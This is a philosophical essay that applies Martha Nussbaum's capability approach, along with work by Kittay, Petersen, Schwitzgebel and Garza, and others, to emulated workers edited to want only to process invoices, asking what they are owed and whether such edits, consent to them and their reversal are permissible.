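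Arneson also questions why opportunities should matter in themselves. He thinks we would have no duty to give someone valuable opportunities if we were certain they would do no good to her or anyone else. We are hardly ever certain of this with human beings, but the company knows that the fixed worker will only ever use a free Sunday for invoices, so it could cite Arneson to justify cancelling free Sundays. But the same argument gives the company a reason to consider reversing the edit. If friendship would make the worker's life better and only the edit prevents it, restoring the worker's ability to want friends could do it far more good than any number of free Sundays. Whether that gain would be worth the joy the worker lost depends on the weights that Arneson leaves open.

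## Which standard the worker is measured against

The fixed worker does badly on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, but its owner could object that she wrote the list for human beings. Perhaps the worker has no more reason to complain about missing out on the choir than a goldfish has to complain that it cannot read.

### Losing a capability and lacking one

When a pianist crushes her hand, we can identify the capability she lost by comparing her with herself before the injury. A girl in a village without a school lacks a capability she never had, so to identify it we need some standard for what she ought to have. Everyone is without countless abilities, such as the ability of some birds to navigate by magnetic fields, and we don't usually count these gaps as deprivations.

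There are three things to compare the edited worker with:

- the mind before the edit, which shows what someone has lost
- an unedited copy, which shows what the worker could have done if the company had skipped the edit
- the threshold, which shows whether the worker has what justice requires, whatever it had before

Comparing a person with her earlier self can give a different answer from comparing her with Nussbaum's thresholds. If an editor turned a concert violinist into an average amateur, she would lose a great deal without falling below any threshold. A girl who has never had a school to attend is below one, even though she hasn't lost anything.

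### Three ways to make a worker

Suppose the company wants to make a stripped worker, one that indisputably lacks the abilities, from a human original named Ruth. How the company makes the worker affects who, if anyone, has lost those abilities.

The company might edit a mind that is already running. Suppose Ruth has died, and an emulation of her has spent a year singing in a choir and phoning her brother when an engineer deletes everything except the invoicing. If the worker is still the same individual, it has lost the choir and the brother. If the change is so great that the worker is somebody new, the earlier emulation has lost everything, much as if it had died, and the worker has lost nothing. The edit harms someone in either case, so the company's choice of a theory of personal identity affects only who that is.

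Ruth might also still be alive. The company scans her on Friday, edits the file over the weekend and starts the copy on Monday, and Ruth still has her rehearsal on Tuesday. The copy has never had a conscious moment in which it could sing. Some philosophers would say that Ruth's past belongs to both of them, so the copy could sing until Friday and has since lost the ability. But it seems at least as natural to say that the copy began on Monday and has no earlier self to be compared with.

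Comparing the worker with an unedited copy may show that the edit harmed it. A child left deaf by a drug taken in pregnancy never had any hearing to lose, but most people would say that the drug harmed her, because she would have been able to hear without it. The same reasoning applies to the worker only if it would have existed without the edit. If the unedited copy would have been somebody else, the worker would never have existed without the edit, so it cannot complain that it would have been better off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It would mean that an engineer could avoid harming a worker by changing it enough to make it somebody else, which would be odd.

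Running an unedited copy alongside the worker would show what the engineer had removed, but not that the worker could have been the one to keep it, so the comparison would not settle which standard to measure the worker against.

Finally, engineers might build an invoice worker from scratch, without scanning anybody. This worker is closer to the willing servants that Bales imagines and is not strictly an edited worker, because it has no earlier self or unedited version. The engineers could have built a mind with wider interests, but that would presumably have been a different mind, so nobody has lost anything.

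| How the company makes the worker | Compared with the mind before the edit | Compared with an unedited copy | Compared with the human threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits an emulation that is already running | A great loss, either to the worker or to the emulation it replaced | Worse off, if it is still the same individual | Below |
| Edits a copy before it first runs, while Ruth lives on | No loss, unless the copy shares Ruth's past | Worse off, if it would have existed without the edit | Below |
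| Builds a worker from scratch | No earlier mind | No unedited copy | Below, if the human threshold applies to it at all |

The last column does not depend on anyone having lost anything. Nussbaum quotes Adam Smith's remark that a lack of education leaves people "mutilated and deformed" in an essential part of their character, and the children he had in mind had never been to school. She also compares the dignity of people in bad conditions to an unpaid promissory note, which may have gone unpaid since the day it was signed.

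If the only possible complaint were about losing capabilities, a careful company could avoid it by doing all its editing before it switched a worker on, or by building its workers new. The capability threshold allows a complaint even when nothing was lost, as long as the threshold applies to the worker.

### Nussbaum's two conditions

Nussbaum holds that someone is entitled to reach the threshold only if they are a child of human parents and capable of at least some active striving. This excludes people in a permanent vegetative state and anencephalic infants, who are born without most of their brain.

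An emulation has no parents in the ordinary sense, since a company made it with a scanner. If it is Ruth herself, continuing after her body has died, then her parents are its parents. If Ruth is still alive, it is more like a clone. In *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2008) sees no threat to human dignity in cloning as such. She notes that identical twins do not lack dignity, and argues that a clone has as much dignity as the original person because it has the strivings, or basic capabilities, on which dignity rests. But she worries that people might create clones as an underclass to supply organs to the privileged, as in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*. A workforce of edited copies would be happier than such clones, but it would also be an underclass.

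The comparison with a clone is limited because a clone has a human body and an emulation does not. Nussbaum's condition about parents is meant to include people. She explains that she used to base people's entitlements on their basic capabilities alone. This was risky because people in power have often decided too quickly that women, racial minorities or disabled people lacked reason or the capacity for choice. It also left out some people with severe mental disabilities, whichever single capacity she picked. She now gives full and equal dignity to any child of human parents who has any of a wide range of basic capabilities. Using the condition to exclude a copy of a woman who plainly qualified would reverse its purpose, although the company's lawyers could fairly reply that the wording excludes the copy.

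A worker built from scratch has no human parents, however that phrase is interpreted. It could still have dignity, because Nussbaum thinks animals have dignity too, but it would be unclear which list of capabilities applies to it.

All the workers easily meet the condition of active striving. Even the stripped worker strives all day, so it would be very strange to group it with someone in a permanent vegetative state. The fixed worker is a harder case. Nussbaum describes human capacities as tending toward development and exercise and needing room for both, which is why it is a harm to confine them. The fixed worker can still sing, but it no longer has any tendency to do so. One could argue that such a capacity is only a tool, and that nobody is obliged to let the worker use it.

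Nussbaum's condition requires only that the person strive for something, not that each capacity strive separately. A severely disabled child who reaches out only for hugs still has a claim to every capability on Nussbaum's list. By the same rule, a worker that strives only to process invoices would have that claim too.

Nussbaum denies that the list simply describes what human beings are like by nature, though the mention of parents might suggest it. An account of human nature tells us what we could become, and we then have to judge which of those possibilities are worth supporting. People are born with the capacity for cruelty, she says, but we would not call a child mutilated if her upbringing had kept it from developing. So an editor who removed only an emulation's cruelty would have taken nothing that counts by this standard.

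### The same list for Sesha

Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* discusses three young people with disabilities. Silvers and Stein summarise her descriptions in *Disability and the Social Contract*. Jamie Bérubé, who has Down syndrome, is a witty Beatles fan. Nussbaum's nephew Arthur, who has Asperger and Tourette syndromes, understands the theory of relativity but has few social skills. Sesha Kittay has cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability. She loves pretty dresses, dancing to music in her wheelchair and hugging her parents, but she is unlikely ever to do most of what practical reason involves.

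Nussbaum uses the same list of capabilities for all three as for everyone else. In her 2008 essay, she argues that giving some citizens the right to vote or own property and denying it to others would be an intolerable failure of equal respect. She adds that a single list gives society a strong incentive to develop each person's abilities as far as possible, whereas a shorter list for Sesha would make it easy to stop trying.

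When guardians help such people exercise their capabilities, Nussbaum wants them to act in as few areas of life as possible, preferably by assisting the person rather than replacing her. In her example, a guardian votes on behalf of a young woman with a profound disability. The guardian tries to follow the woman's preferences, and uses her own judgment only if she cannot find out what they are.

A guardian for the edited worker would have the opposite problem, because the worker's preferences are clear and all concern invoices. Following them would mean voting, spending and choosing company exactly as the editor intended, while ignoring them would mean overruling an adult who can explain precisely what it wants. Nussbaum's model works because a disabled woman's preferences, however hard to discover, are evidence of what matters to her. It is less clear what a guardian should do with preferences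 that the worker's employer installed.

In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum also writes that society should cure Sesha's condition if doctors could bring her up to the threshold, and that a decent society would prevent such severe impairments in the womb if genetic engineering allowed it. She does not extend the argument to Down syndrome, Asperger syndrome, blindness or deafness. If a decent society would remove an impairment like Sesha's before birth, it could hardly let a company install a comparable one before a copy's first run. This argument is strongest for the stripped worker. The fixed worker can reason and speak as well as Ruth, so applying the argument to it would require showing that its impairment, though quite unlike Sesha's, is as severe.

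The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, Sesha's mother, objects to the standard itself. She would rather introduce her daughter by what Sesha can do, such as give hugs and kisses and delight in the feel of water, than by what she cannot. A norm of human life that makes Sesha's look like a tragic failure seems to her to misdescribe a life with a great deal of joy and love. Because everyone is some mother's child, Kittay bases people's moral claims on relationships of care instead of capacities.

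Silvers and Stein also raise practical worries about a threshold based on what is typical of the species. It could stigmatise people who will never reach it and pressure people to accept treatment they do not want. For example, once cochlear implants exist, hearing people may expect deaf people to use them instead of sign language interpreters. A deaf person is formally free to refuse, but others may blame her for it.

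Nussbaum can reply that the list measures what a society has provided, not what a person is worth. Sesha's dignity is equal to anyone's whether or not she reaches the threshold. Taking voting or education off the list for her would not improve her life, and officials have used the supposed limits of disabled children as an excuse to keep them out of school. This reply answers the charge that the list ranks people, but it does not fully answer Kittay's complaint about tragedy, because Nussbaum still thinks something has gone wrong when a human being cannot do most of the things on the list.

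The company might use Kittay's argument to claim that if Sesha can have a good life with few of the ten capabilities, so can the worker, and that it is insulting to call either of them deprived. But Kittay's case for Sesha's life rests largely on her relationships. Sesha loves her parents and they love her, while the fixed worker has no interest in anyone. The worker might well fare worse under a standard based on relationships than under Nussbaum's list, where its education and memory at least count in its favor. If Ruth's mother were alive, she would probably not be comforted to hear that her daughter's copy was happy but no longer cared whether she rang.

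### Each species has its own form of life

In *The Moral Status of Animals*, Nussbaum (2006) argues that each creature should be able to flourish in its own way, not by a human standard. A chimpanzee can learn some human language, but it doesn't need it to get along well with other chimpanzees, so nobody has a duty to teach it. A child with Down syndrome may have some abilities comparable to a chimpanzee's, but she can flourish only as a human being, and her disability can cut her off from friendships and family life that other people have.

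She adopts a related idea from the philosopher James Rachels, that a creature's complexity affects what can harm it. For example, it makes no sense to complain that a worm has no autonomy or that a rabbit has no vote.

This standard does not depend on whether the animal minds how it lives. Nussbaum says even a "comfortable immobility" would be wrong for a horse, an elephant or a gorilla, because such animals characteristically live a life full of movement and company. In *Animal Capabilities, Ethics, and Law*, she gives the example of a dolphin that has only ever lived in a small pen. It may feel no pain at being without the open sea and a large group of other dolphins, but it still lacks its characteristic form of life, which it would prefer if it knew about it.

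The dolphin is rather like the indifferent worker, which might ask for more free Sundays once it had heard a choir. Nussbaum's last remark about the dolphin does not help with the fixed worker, because that worker remembers the choir well and still prefers working on invoices. Her verdict on the horse might help, because she gives it without mentioning what the horse would prefer.

In a later book, *Justice for Animals*, Nussbaum starts with the same ten headings for other animals that she uses for humans, and hopes that people who know each species well will eventually write better lists. Since this allows for new lists, the company may want to write one for its workers.

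### A list with one item

A company could claim that its workers are not human but a new kind of being, whose characteristic life consists of processing invoices and whose list of central capabilities has only that one item. The workers would then not need choir practice, just as chimpanzees do not need grammar lessons.

The company can support this with Nussbaum's own reasoning. She uses the human list for a severely disabled child partly because the child will live among human beings and cannot go off "to live happily with the chimps in the forest". The invoicers can do something very like this, since a thousand copies in a data centre could form a community in which nobody sings, wants a brother or feels out of place.

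The trouble is that this argument would excuse any edit. It goes as follows:

1. A being is deprived only if it falls short of the form of life of its kind.
2. Its kind depends on the abilities and wants it has now.
3. So when an editor removes an ability or a want, the standard no longer includes it.

If a worker is measured against the standard for its own kind, every reduction passes, because the edit also changes the worker's kind. An editor who deletes friendship and language makes a kind of being that needs neither friends nor conversation. Even an edit that leaves a worker with nothing to do but enjoy the number seven would pass. A surgeon who destroyed a patient's capacity for love could likewise argue that she now belonged to a loveless kind and was a fine example of it.

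Nobody would accept this from the surgeon, so the second premise must be false, at least for human patients. Nussbaum rejects it when she refuses to base Sesha's list of capabilities on Sesha's abilities. But she does not say what would determine which kind a being belongs to if somebody had copied it from a human and then altered it.

One answer starts from Nussbaum's claim that norms do not come straight from nature, so the edit can change what the worker is like without making friendship less valuable. This works well for the fixed worker, which still has nearly all of Ruth's abilities and could have put them to good use. It works less well for the stripped worker, because lacking a valuable ability is not always a deprivation. Flying might be wonderful, but people are not deprived because they have no wings. When Nussbaum evaluates a creature's powers, she begins with those it could develop,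 and the stripped worker has only one left. But if only its present powers counted, the company could strengthen its case by deleting more of them.

We could block this by looking at where the worker came from. The editor started with a human mind, so the result is a damaged human mind, just as the surgeon's patient is a damaged human being. Nussbaum similarly says that people whose development was stunted by bad conditions keep their human dignity and their claim to equal respect. If that claim survives decades of poverty, it presumably survives editing too.

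But an individual's origin cannot fully determine the standard either. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a newborn chimpanzee that receives gene therapy and grows up with the intelligence of a ten-year-old child. Later, brain damage reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee. By the standard of its species, nothing is now wrong with it, but it seems to have suffered a terrible misfortune. The standard apparently rose when the chimpanzee gained new powers and did not fall when it lost them.

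There is a reason for the standard to rise and never fall, though this may look suspiciously convenient. Gaining a valuable power gives an individual a new good that it can lose, and taking the power away does not show that the good was worthless. On this view, the worker made from a running emulation falls short both as a human and compared with its own past. A copy edited before its first run has no past of its own, so the case against the edit depends more on treating what the editor started with as human. Neither reason for using the human list applies to a worker built from scratch.

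### Hens that do not mind

A real version of the problem exists in farming. Some hens are born blind from an inherited condition, and in crowded sheds they seem to peck and injure each other less than sighted hens do. If farmers are going to crowd their hens anyway, blind ones may suffer less, yet many people feel that breeding hens to be blind would be the wrong solution. The philosopher Paul Thompson called this the blind chicken problem.

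Another philosopher, Bernard Rollin, discussed a case closer to the edited worker. Hens have a strong drive to build a nest before laying, which they cannot satisfy in a bare cage. Rollin asked whether it would be wrong to remove the genes behind this drive so that hens could lay contentedly in cages. He thought changing the cages would be better, but that removing the drive would not be wrong in itself. His rule was that genetically altered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock would have been in the same conditions. The invoice company's edit would satisfy this rule, because a worker that loves invoices is far happier at its desk than an unedited Ruth would be.

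Nussbaum's remarks on captive animals support the opposite conclusion. If comfortable immobility is wrong for a horse, a comfortable cage is probably wrong for a hen. Blindness takes away a large part of a hen's ordinary life, even if it spares her some injuries. A capability theorist would ask why the farmer altered the hen instead of changing the shed to suit her.

But one of Nussbaum's examples gives Rollin some support. She thinks a tiger's ability to kill small animals has no value in itself, but its ability to use its predatory nature may matter because it lets the tiger avoid painful frustration. A tiger in a zoo cannot hunt, but the Bronx Zoo found that a large ball on a rope, whose weight and resistance stand in for a gazelle's, seems to satisfy it. If the ball's only purpose is to prevent frustration, a tiger without the urge to hunt would not need one. Similarly, if nesting matters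 to a hen only because it prevents frustration, removing her drive to nest takes nothing from her.

Much therefore depends on whether a capability is good only because lacking it hurts. That may be true of hunting for a tiger, but Nussbaum plainly thinks it is not true of free movement for a horse. It seems even less true of friendship for human beings, who value their friends for much more than protection against loneliness. Ruth might lose very little if an edit removed her loneliness, but she would lose something good in itself if it removed her capacity to care about her brother.

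Dogs are a harder case for anyone who wants to keep standards fixed. Breeders made them from wolves over thousands of years, and the standard seems to have changed because the animals did. Nobody thinks a spaniel is deprived because it cannot bring down an elk. But we do not accept everything breeders have done. A pug that struggles to breathe is badly off, even if that is typical of pugs. We accept the spaniel because it can run, play, explore and form close attachments, not merely because it belongs to a recognised breed. If invoicers want their own list, we should ask how good a life it describes, and a life with only one item on its list is not a very good one.

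### The case for a different list

The company has a better argument that does not rely on the edit. What is good for a digital mind might differ greatly from what is good for a human. Much of Nussbaum's list reflects the needs of creatures that eat, sleep, age, fall ill and spend years as helpless children. An emulation does not need food or shelter of the usual kind. If it was backed up last night, it might lose only a day's memories in an accident that would kill a human. Rest matters to people partly because they get tired, and companionship may matter to them partly because their ancestors could not survive alone. A mind built without these needs might be no worse off for lacking the things that meet them.

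Nussbaum has particular reason to take this seriously, because she criticises what she calls the "So Like Us" approach, which gives legal protection to great apes, elephants and whales because they resemble humans. She thinks resemblance is the wrong reason to treat an animal well, and that we should study each form of life in its own strangeness. Judging a digital mind by how much of a human life it has looks like the same mistake. She also says that we should not simply apply her principles to new cases in bioethics, because a new case may give us reason to doubt the principles. And she distrusts appeals to what is "natural". She writes that in countries with very low life expectancy, many people probably believe it is natural to die early, although the real causes are poverty and unequal access to medical care.

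The expense of meeting the workers' claims is also a practical motive for wanting a separate list. Mark Stein objects that Nussbaum gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, even when a fortune would barely improve their lives and could never bring them up to it. A company could create a million such people in a week. If each had a full human claim, meeting those claims could use up the budget for everyone else. This is a difficulty for Nussbaum, but it doesn't show what is good for the workers, and the expense might equally be a reason not to make them.

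The argument from difference shows that the human list shouldn't be treated as final for every possible mind, but it doesn't show that the right list for a digital mind would be short. Two copies might be able to share a memory directly, which humans can't do. A digital mind might slow itself down to watch a forest grow, or spend centuries on a single question. A list made for digital minds could easily have more than the human list's ten items, and a worker that wanted only invoices might fall even further short of it.

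The argument is also weakest for the workers it is supposed to help. Before the edit, Ruth's emulation had a human being's attachments, memories and habits of thought, and it missed her brother even though it was software. What was good for it then was much the same as what was good for Ruth. It later became indifferent to all this because the engineer edited it, not because digital minds differ from human ones.

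A worker built from scratch is a different case. If it were about as simple as a worm and took pleasure in sorting numbers, Rachels's point would apply, and it would make little sense to object that it had no vote. But a worker that can negotiate with suppliers, follow a novel and explain why people value friendship is complex enough to be harmed by a lack of autonomy, if complexity is what makes the difference. Under Nussbaum's method, we would then ask which of its powers are worth developing, without assuming that the answer must match the human list or the company's purpose in building it.

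## What the approach would forbid, allow and require

A parliament might have to pass laws about invoice workers long before philosophers agree on which list of capabilities suits them. It would have to decide whether Ruth may agree to have a copy of herself edited, whether engineers may build such workers from scratch, and what to do about the workers already running.

### Signing for a copy

Suppose the company offers Ruth a year's wages for permission to copy her and edit the copy. She reads the contract, talks to a lawyer and signs.

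Nussbaum has no general rule against choices that destroy a person's own capabilities, such as selling an organ, taking hard drugs or playing dangerous sports. She thinks people can reasonably disagree about these choices, and she would mostly leave them to politics. She notes that the usual compromises do not always make sense, since the law has often allowed alcohol and banned marijuana. She is firmer about children, whose capabilities she thinks nobody may destroy, and about slavery. She writes that virtually everyone who uses the capability approach would prohibit slavery even if a majority favoured it and the slave had signed up voluntarily.

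Nussbaum used to be stricter about adults. In a 2000 book quoted in Begon's *Capabilities for All?* (2017), she held that interference would often be justified when adults "want to sign away a major capability in a permanent way". A permanent edit that removes nearly every interest a person has would be an obvious case for that rule.

Selling an organ is a poor comparison for what Ruth has done. If she sold a kidney, she would bear the loss herself, but here she keeps the money and somebody else, the emulation, processes the invoices. The comparison works only if Ruth is dying and expects to continue as the emulation, so that the capabilities at stake are her own.

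A child is a closer comparison, because the copy begins life in a condition that someone else chose for it. The company could reply that parents must guess what their child will want, whereas the copy starts with Ruth's opinions and remembers signing the form. This is good evidence of what the copy would have wanted at the moment of the scan. But Ruth could sign cheerfully on Friday partly because she would still go to choir on Tuesday. A copy that woke unedited on Saturday would learn that it would not be going, and it might change its mind.

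The company could find out by waking the copy and asking. It would then have to support every copy that refused, which gives it a reason not to ask. If Ruth's past belongs to the copy too, her signature might bind the copy as much as it binds her. Even then, the ban on slavery contracts shows that some signatures should not bind the person who signed.

### Slavery and amputation

Suppose the copy wakes up, thinks it over and agrees to the edit, so that an adult is now choosing it for herself. In *Policy Without Paternalism*, the philosopher Jessica Begon (2013) defends a version of the capability approach that respects voluntary choices of this kind. She tests it on the cases of people who want to become slaves or lose a limb.

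Begon roughly defines slavery as a work contract with no limits on what the master can order and no exit clause. She argues that giving up control is not wrong in itself, even when it is irreversible. Monks and nuns, for example, let a rule govern almost every moment of their day, and some people choose to be sterilised. She thinks the problem with slavery is the master, who profits from getting people to sign and can then keep them from a life they want and could otherwise have.

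A state can refuse to enforce a slavery contract without judging the person who signed it. Courts already decline to uphold grossly unfair contracts, and a state may not want to take part in exploitation. Begon also doubts that many slaves would have signed voluntarily, since masters have a motive to coerce people and poor people have few alternatives. She expects a state would ban slavery in practice. If a truly voluntary market in slaves were possible, she thinks it should be legal, perhaps with an exit clause.

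Part of her objection does not apply to the fixed worker, because its owner doesn't keep it from anything it wants. But the company still profits from every signature, and it may be making its offer to people in debt. One signature could let it run a thousand copies, so it can afford to spend heavily on persuading people to sign. An exit clause would protect the indifferent worker, which might later want to leave, but the fixed worker could never want to use it.

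Amputation is different because nobody needs to profit much from it. Some people have a deep and lasting desire to lose a healthy limb that does not feel like part of their body. Begon would let them have the operation after screening like that used for sex reassignment surgery, which she says includes psychological tests and several years of living as the desired sex. She thinks we should judge whether a choice is voluntary by how the person came to make it and how it fits with their other desires, however strange the choice is.

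On this view, an emulation might earn the right to the edit by doing nothing but invoices for two years and still asking for it. But unlike a person who has lost a leg, the edited worker could not regret the change or make new plans. Begon accepts that people may give up control over their own future. Nussbaum's later position would probably leave the matter to politics, and her earlier one would forbid it. Neither position lets Ruth pass the screening on the copy's behalf, just as a surgeon could not amputate a stranger's leg because Ruth had wanted it gone for years.

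Consenting to the edit is also different from consenting to belong to the company. A law could permit the edit but void the clause that makes the worker company property. The worker would then be legally free to resign, but the company might not object, since an edited worker would never do so.

### Designing a worker that wants to serve

Engineers who build a worker from nothing have nobody to ask for consent. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argues that building such a worker is permissible. His example is a robot that is as intelligent as a person and loves doing laundry.

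Petersen does not defend slavery, which he takes to require making someone work against their will. He also calls it "uncontroversially wrong" to give an existing person servile desires that she would have objected to beforehand. His argument therefore does not justify a company in editing a running emulation without its agreement.

Petersen begins with dogs. Breeders made retrievers that love to fetch, and nobody wrongs a retriever by letting it fetch. He does not think this would obviously become wrong if the dog were as clever as a person and still loved fetching. A robot's passion for clean laundry would be arbitrary, but so is the human liking for tea.

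The main objection is that the same reasoning would permit engineering human beings to love drudgery, which most people find repulsive. Petersen looks for a moral theory that explains why this is wrong and also condemns the robots, and he does not find one:

- A follower of Kant cares about autonomy. If the robot can set its own ends, then letting it do laundry respects them. If it cannot, it is no more wronged than a washing machine.
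- A follower of Aristotle can say that there is a way human beings are meant to live, but there is no such way for robots.
- A follower of Mill can object that the robot has low pleasures in place of higher ones. But the engineers have not taken a better life away from anyone. They have added a contented launderer to the world, and if that makes the world worse, so does the birth of a dolphin.

Petersen admits that the last step leads to an unsolved problem. If adding happy but limited lives never makes things worse, it is hard to avoid concluding that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

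A capability theorist could accept all of this, because it concerns whether the engineers may create the worker. Nussbaum's threshold concerns what people owe someone who already exists. A poor couple may do nothing wrong by having a baby, and their child still has a claim to schooling. A state could likewise allow engineers to build invoice workers and require them to provide whatever capabilities those workers were owed. The expense might deter the engineers even without a ban.

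### The freedom to explore other values

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) reply to Petersen in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. They use Douglas Adams's example of a talking cow that comes to the table, recommends its own rump and is offended when a diner orders salad. The cow is happy and appears to consent. But it has a mind like the diners' and values its life less than their dinner, and Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its designers for not giving it self-respect.

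The invoice worker is devoted to an activity, not to pleasing anyone, so it is closer to another of their examples. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft that dives into the Sun as soon as it wakes, collecting data for science and enjoying itself immensely. Schwitzgebel and Garza find this case harder to judge, because a scientist might reasonably think such a mission worth dying for. (They would object if the probe were to die testing the temperature of a can of soda, and invoices may be nearer to the soda.)

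Schwitzgebel and Garza compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, meets people with other values and eventually chooses to become a solar scientist. It then makes the same dive for the same reasons. The two probes may differ only in their memories, but Second Probe had a chance to want something else. They therefore propose that any AI with a humanlike ability to reflect on its values should have a proper opportunity, over time, to explore and perhaps adopt other values.

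This standard is very close to Nussbaum's capability of practical reason. Both require that people be able to form their own idea of a good life, and both allow them to choose a life of processing invoices. Editing a worker to want only that work violates both, because it removes that ability.

But the proposed rule is about how a mind came to have its values, while a capability is something a person has or lacks now. If Second Probe locked its values the day before launch, the rule would seem to allow it, because the probe had already had its chance. Nussbaum would still count the lock as a loss, since she wants people to keep their practical reason throughout their lives. The capability approach also could not explain what is worse about Sun Probe's case without reference to its past.

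The rule also covers only minds that can reflect as humans do, so an engineer might try to avoid it by building a worker that loves processing invoices but cannot wonder whether they matter. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that such a worker should also be incapable of pleasure, pain and conscious thought, because they advise against creating minds when nobody would know how much moral consideration to give them. Nussbaum's threshold, unlike this rule, protects human beings who cannot reflect much at all.

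Petersen is closer to his critics than their conclusions suggest. He thinks the ability to reject one's own desires is probably part of being a person, and he says that a robot that reasons its way out of loving laundry must be free to leave. He expects this to be very hard, as it was for Gandhi to give up eating. His robot is therefore an indifferent worker whose tastes are unusually hard to change, and he has not defended building a fixed one. He and his critics still disagree about whether a change of mind that difficult is a real opportunity, since few workers would ever find out what else they liked if giving up invoice work were as hard as giving up food.

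Even if building servile workers is wrong, it may not warrant criminal punishment. Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, compares the designer to a professor who steers a trusting student into his own field by concealing other careers. The professor behaves badly, but imprisoning him would be excessive. Slipping a mind-control pill into her water would be worse, because it would override values she had developed independently of him. Chomanski argues that designing a new mind cannot be wrong in this way, because the mind has no earlier values to override.

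By this reasoning, someone who edits a running emulation against its will is like the professor with the pill. The comparison with bad career advice also works poorly for a fixed worker, even one built from scratch, because a student who regrets choosing philosophy can still change careers, whereas the worker can't. Chomanski himself allows that some prohibitions may be necessary for extremely servile beings.

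Schwitzgebel and Garza concede that an AI with open values could be less useful and more dangerous than one with fixed values, and that it might be wiser never to create it. Schwitzgebel's *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025) opens with Klara, the devoted robot of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, who ends up in a junkyard, content with her years of service. He argues that a person with proper self-respect cannot be relied on to serve human interests when they conflict with her own. An invoice company might lose only a few workers who would rather sing in the choir, but makers of more powerful minds would risk much more. Nussbaum's thresholds do not oblige anyone to take that risk, because they create no duty to bring new minds into existence.

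### Making the worker play

Nussbaum's usual rule is that governments should provide capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. Under this rule, once an edited worker is running, the government should not interfere even if the worker spends every free Sunday on invoices.

The rule has exceptions. The philosopher Rutger Claassen has examined cases in which a capability theory promotes functionings rather than capabilities. They include cases where people cannot choose voluntarily and cases where a functioning serves as training for a later capability. Compulsory schooling fits both, because children are not yet ready to decide for themselves and will need what they learn.

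Whether the fixed worker chooses voluntarily depends on the test. Begon asks whether a person decides freely, with full information, and in a way that fits her other desires. The worker knows all about Sundays, nobody threatens it, and its wish to work conflicts with nothing else it wants. It passes more easily than any human could, but only because the editing removed every desire that might have conflicted. If we also ask how it came to make the choice, as Begon recommends, we find that an engineer arranged it. On balance this seems a good reason to say that the choice is not voluntary.

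That might justify making the worker play, but compulsion would fail because the worker would treat choir practice as one more task. Compulsion can provide regular backups and reliable hardware, but not the functionings the fixed worker most lacks.

Training is more promising for the indifferent worker, which might love the choir after a month of rehearsals. But it is an adult, and Nussbaum would not force a human workaholic to attend. A milder option is for the company to make Sundays free by default. Begon discusses Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's argument that people often have no settled preference, so many more of them join a pension scheme when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in. An indifferent worker that has to apply for a free Sunday will probably never apply. If it has Sundays free unless it asks to work, it may try a rehearsal, and it can still say no.

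Nussbaum's writings also give other grounds for promoting functioning itself, not only capabilities. According to Begon, Nussbaum's 2000 book held that health, affiliation, dignity and practical reason might be important enough to promote directly. By 2011 the only exception she made for adults was respect. The law can protect respect for the fixed worker by stopping people from selling or humiliating it, whether or not the worker cares. Her earlier rule about permanent losses would also stop the worker from trading its backups, or its consent to another edit, for more invoices.

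A surrogate could enforce these protections, for example by checking the hardware or objecting to a sale, but she could not enjoy a day off on the worker's behalf.

### Restoring its wants

Only another edit could give the fixed worker new interests. Suppose the engineers have kept a record of Ruth's original wants, and a court is considering whether to order the company to restore them. The worker objects because it would then process fewer invoices.

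Petersen's rule against giving people desires they would have objected to was meant to condemn edits like the company's. But the edited worker now exists and has a will of its own, so the same reasoning seems to count against reversing the edit. By Chomanski's argument, the reversal is less objectionable than the original edit because it would override values the engineer installed, rather than values that had developed independently of the engineer. Still, the worker may have lived happily with its new values for twenty years.

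The distinction between capabilities and functionings suggests that the engineers could remove only the lock on the worker's wants, so that experience could change them. Restoring Ruth's longing for the choir would push the worker towards one particular way of living. Removing the lock would turn the fixed worker into an indifferent one. It would still love invoices as much as before, and it might always love them.

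This edit would still be against the worker's will, since a worker that thought ahead would realise it might one day lose interest in its job. It might also come to miss a brother who had died in the meantime. But the edit would take away none of its present joy, and it would provide the opportunity that Nussbaum wants people to have, as do Schwitzgebel and Garza. If a capability theorist could justify any forced edit, it would be this one. The case for it is strongest if the company made the original edit to a running emulation without asking, and weaker if the emulation chose that edit after careful screening.

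The other workers need different things:

| Worker | What others could provide without another edit | What would need another edit |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent worker | Free time by default, invitations, and protection from sale and further edits | Nothing |
| Fixed worker | Respect, secure hardware, and protection from sale and further edits | Removing the lock on its wants |
| Stripped worker | The same as for the fixed worker | Restoring its abilities, and removing the lock if there is one |
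| Confined worker | Time, company and a place to use its abilities, with the same protections | Nothing, unless its wants are also locked |

The stripped worker might not object to regaining its abilities, as long as they did not interfere with its work. But if its wants stayed locked, it would only become a fixed worker.

### The charge of paternalism

A critic could call all this paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. The usual reply is that the capability approach forces nobody to take the opportunities it offers. That works for the indifferent and confined workers, since a free Sunday doesn't override any decision they've made. It works less well for the fixed worker, because offering it opportunities is harmless but pointless, and any change to what it wants would be made against its will.

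Begon replies more carefully that it is paternalistic to substitute our judgement for someone's voluntary choice about her own life, but not to check that the choice is voluntary. For example, we may stop a walker to tell her that the bridge ahead is rotten, and let her go on if she still wants to cross. The check works because people sometimes turn back. The fixed worker will say it is sure whatever we tell it, so we learn nothing from its answer. We would have to look at the edit to decide whether its choice was voluntary.

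If the state acts on the company instead of the worker, it need not claim to know better than the worker how it should live. It can refuse to enforce the company's contracts, or ban the edit for future copies, because it objects to what the company is doing. This justification works for every version of the worker, but the measures only restrain the company. They do not widen what a worker whose desires are fixed can want.

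### The charge of perfectionism

In this debate, perfectionism means that a state imposes one view of the good life. Eric Nelson points out that Nussbaum's list includes things that some people consider worthless or even wrong. For example, a celibate may believe that sexual satisfaction is sinful, and a misanthrope may see no value in company. Claassen and Marcus Düwell add a "Humourless Warrior" who has no use for play and resents paying for other people to play.

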